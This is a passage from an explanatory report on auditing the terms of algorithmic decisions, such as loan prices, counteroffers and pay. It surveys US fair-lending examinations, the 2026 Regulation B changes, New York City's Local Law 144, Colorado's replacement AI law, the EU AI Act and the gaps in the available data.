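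The entry therefore depends on the applicant's response as well as the lender's decision. In the earlier example, Groups A and B each had 60 approvals out of 100, but 20 of Group B's were counteroffers. If all 20 applicants accept, the adverse impact ratio is 1.0. If only five accept, Group B has 45 approvals and the ratio is 0.75, which fails the four-fifths rule, even though the lender made the same offers. An approval audit will make a lender look fairer when applicants accept its poor offers because they have nowhere else to borrow.

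Federal law requires lenders to give their reasons to applicants they refuse, but not to borrowers who accept a counteroffer. Another federal rule requires lenders to notify borrowers who get materially worse terms because of their credit reports. A lender can avoid sending these notices by giving all its applicants their credit scores. Neither rule requires a lender to tell a woman what a similar man paid.

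### What bank examiners already test

Research on algorithmic fairness has mostly neglected the terms of decisions, but bank examiners do consider them. US bank regulators' joint fair lending examination procedures, issued in 1999 and revised in 2009, treat approval, pricing and steering as separate risks.

Examiners reviewing pricing look for price gaps between groups and for loan officers or brokers who can choose the rate and earn more by charging more. When reviewing steering, they check whether the lender has clear standards for deciding who gets a prime or subprime loan. They can then compare the files of similar borrowers and ask the lender to explain any differences.

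Auditing terms therefore predates Majumdar and colleagues' work, at least in lending. They contribute a method for estimating how terms affect later outcomes. The examination procedures do not apply to courts, hospitals or employers. The public rarely sees examiners' findings because the reports are confidential.

In July 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, told its examiners to stop looking for disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral policy harms one group more than others. Examiners can still look for lenders that deliberately charge similar borrowers different prices.

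### Credit rules and unintended price gaps

The fintech lender that Coots and colleagues audited overcharged women relative to their risk, apparently because its software estimated that risk incorrectly. Nobody seems to have intended this, so a woman who sued would probably have to rely on disparate impact. She would first have to identify a policy that disproportionately harms women. The lender would then have to show that the policy meets a legitimate business need. Even if it did, she could still win by showing that a less harmful policy would meet the same need.

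Regulation B recognised disparate-impact claims from 1977 until July 21, 2026. The amended rule, as quoted in NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, covers neutral criteria only if they serve as proxies for characteristics such as race "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals". The change followed an April 2025 executive order directing agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their rules and enforcement. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the CFPB had already told Congress it was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination instead.

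The CFPB interprets the credit law as a ban on intentional discrimination, mainly because of the statute's wording. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* explains that the Supreme Court allowed disparate impact claims about housing and age discrimination because those statutes refer to effects, in phrases such as "otherwise adversely affect". The credit law has no such phrase; it forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics.

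NCLC, a consumer law group, replies that regulators and courts had read the law the other way for nearly 50 years. Congress amended the law several times during that period without objecting, and the Senate report on an early version endorsed the effects test. Most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed the change. The argument based on comparing the statutes is still serious, and the courts have not clearly rejected it. Husch Blackwell notes that one federal appeals court has assumed that the credit law allows these claims, while another has expressly declined to decide whether it does.

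Two lawsuits seek to overturn the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in Washington, arguing in part that the 32-day comment period was too short. The National Urban League and a group of Massachusetts community developers filed the other suit on October 29, with NCLC among their lawyers (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

Two other parts of the rule affect terms. For-profit lenders can no longer use race, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for special programmes, some of which offered better terms to groups that lenders had served poorly. The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying. NCLC fears that lenders will advertise prime loans to some groups and subprime loans to others. An audit of one lender's prime applications could not detect this steering, because the people steered to subprime loans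 would never have applied for a prime loan.

Borrowers can still sue over unintended disparities in mortgage terms under the Fair Housing Act, and some states also allow such suits over other loans. Federal protection is now weakest for car and personal loans. Even under the old rule, nobody had successfully used disparate impact to challenge credit scores as of 2022, according to Kumar and colleagues.

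### New York City's impact ratios

Local Law 144 is much narrower than Title VII. New York City employers that rely substantially on software to screen job candidates or employees seeking promotion must get an independent audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor reports impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women.

For software that selects people, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group. If the software scores people, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the overall median. Suppose a tool scores 400 women and 600 men, and 160 of the women and 340 of the men score above the median. The rates are 40% and 56.7%, so the ratio for women is 0.71. The law sets no minimum ratio, so the employer can publish this figure and keep using the tool,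 although Title VII still applies.

Neither calculation uses pay. Software that only set salaries would probably not need an audit at all, because it would not screen anyone.

Compliance appears to be poor. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of how the city enforces the law. The responsible city department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department had received only two complaints in about two years, but this is weak evidence of compliance. The city's helpline failed to pass on three-quarters of the auditors' test calls correctly, and rejected candidates may not know that software scored them.

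*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) looked for published audits at 391 employers and found 18. The other 373 did not necessarily break the law, since some may not use hiring software and others may have decided that it does not influence their choices enough for the law to apply. Outsiders cannot easily check that decision.

### Colorado's retreat from "cost or terms"

Colorado passed a much broader law in 2024. It covered AI systems that play a substantial part in deciding whether people get services such as loans, housing and insurance, or in setting "the cost or terms of" those services. Companies would have had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination.

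The Colorado AI Act never took effect. Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026) reports that a federal court blocked its enforcement on April 27, 2026. On May 14 the governor signed a replacement that removes the duty to prevent discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) notes that the replacement also drops the requirement for impact assessments. The new law applies from January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it.

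The replacement, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), still mentions prices and other terms, but it counts worse terms as an adverse outcome only if they are likely to "materially limit, delay, or effectively deny, or otherwise fundamentally alter" a person's access to the service. In the earlier example, Group B borrowers paid 13% instead of 10%, or about $770 more each. They still got their loans, so a lender could argue that the higher rate did not limit their access.

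Pay has stronger protection, because a decision that materially reduces someone's compensation counts without this condition. But the law covers only work that creates or may create an employer-employee relationship, so a platform that treats its drivers as independent contractors could argue that the law does not cover their pay. The law also excludes technology used for fraud prevention and routine scheduling that does not materially influence matters such as pay. An insurer might rely on the fraud exclusion to defend software like the claims-sorting system alleged in *Huskey v. State Farm*.

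After an adverse outcome, a company has 30 days to describe the decision and the software's role in it. The person can then ask to correct factual errors and request a human review, but the company must provide the review only if it is "commercially reasonable". To know whether it owes someone a notice about worse terms, the company has to compare that person's terms with those of "similarly situated consumers". An auditor would make a similar comparison, but the company does not have to compare women with men or one race with another.

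### The EU's high-risk list

The EU's AI Act (2024) imposes extra duties on AI systems that it calls high-risk because of their purpose. Several of these purposes involve the terms of a decision.

| Area | What the list covers | What it does not name |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Insurance | Risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance | Car and home insurance |
| Work | Recruitment, promotion, dismissal, and decisions affecting the terms of work | |
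| Public benefits | Eligibility, and decisions to grant, reduce or withdraw benefits | |
| Credit | Assessment of a person's creditworthiness | Interest rates and loan amounts |

The entry on public benefits would cover an algorithm like the one in Arkansas, which cut people's home-care hours without removing them from the programme. A lender could argue that software that only sets interest rates does not assess creditworthiness, though the two are hard to separate when the rate depends on risk.

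The EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their training data for possible biases, and requires organisations that use the systems to keep logs for at least six months. It does not require them to publish a comparison of premiums or wages between groups.

These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for the systems in the table. Goodwin reports that EU bodies reached a political agreement on a delay in May 2026. Such an agreement has no legal force until the EU formally adopts it, so the published amendment is the reliable source for a company's deadline.

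### Which records contain terms

An auditor can compare terms only if somebody recorded them along with each person's group, or with enough information to estimate it. US mortgages have the best public records. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act requires many lenders to report applicants' race and sex. Since 2018, most of these lenders have also had to report interest rates, discount points, lender credits, total loan costs and loan length. Before then, they reported a measure of price only for loans with rates well above the market.

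The records still have gaps. The public version leaves out credit scores and rounds loan amounts. Many small lenders can omit the newer fields, and the CFPB exempts banks with assets of $59 million or less from collecting any of this data in 2026. When an approved applicant turns down a loan, the records include the interest rate but not the discount points, so an auditor cannot tell how good the offer was.

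If a loan applicant asks for $200,000 and accepts a counteroffer of $150,000, the lender reports only the $150,000. If she turns it down, the lender reports a denial and the $200,000 she asked for. An auditor therefore never sees both figures for the same application and cannot calculate what share of each request the lender granted.

For small-business loans, a 2010 law requires lenders to report both the amount requested and the amount approved. The CFPB has removed prices from its rule for collecting the data, so the records will not include them.

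| Information | Mortgages since 2018 | Small business, 2023 rule | Small business, 2026 rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Race and sex | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amount requested and amount approved | Only one | Both | Both |
| Price | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reasons for denial | Yes | Yes | No |

Under the 2026 rule, an auditor could look for a gap in loan size like the one Agier and Szafarz found in Brazil, but could not see what borrowers paid. The rule also covers fewer lenders because it raises the reporting threshold from 100 loans a year to 1,000, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Narrows Small Business Lending Data Collection Requirements*. Lenders do not have to comply until January 1, 2028.

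The CFPB argued for leaving out prices because the law did not require it to collect them and collecting them added to lenders' work, according to Mondaq's *CFPB Issues Final Section 1071 Rule on Small Business Lending Data Collection*. The Center for Responsible Lending (2025) objected when the CFPB proposed the change, arguing that Congress had passed the law to make this market more transparent. The CFPB is right that the statute does not list prices, but leaving them out makes the market less transparent.

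The cost of collecting the data is a weaker objection for mortgages. NCRC, a coalition of community groups, points out that the standard US mortgage application already includes the interest rate, loan length, credit score and borrower's debts relative to income. Lenders need these facts to approve and price the loan.

For most other consumer loans, Regulation B lets lenders ask about race or sex only to test their own compliance, and they must tell applicants that answering is voluntary. Kumar and colleagues say that lenders rarely ask, and cite a suggestion that lenders fear the results would support claims of bias. An outside auditor of car or personal loans therefore usually has to estimate applicants' race or sex and persuade the lender to share the loan terms.

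Records outside lending are less complete. The COMPAS data has no bail terms. The EEOC collected pay data by sex and race from large US employers for 2017 and 2018, then stopped. California collects similar data each year.

The EU has gone further on pay. Its Pay Transparency Directive, which member states had to put into national law by June 7, 2026, requires employers with at least 100 workers to report pay gaps between women and men. If the gap among people doing equal work reaches 5%, and the employer neither justifies it nor fixes it within six months, the employer must review pay jointly with workers' representatives. Employers must also report the overall gap, which reflects who gets the better-paid jobs.
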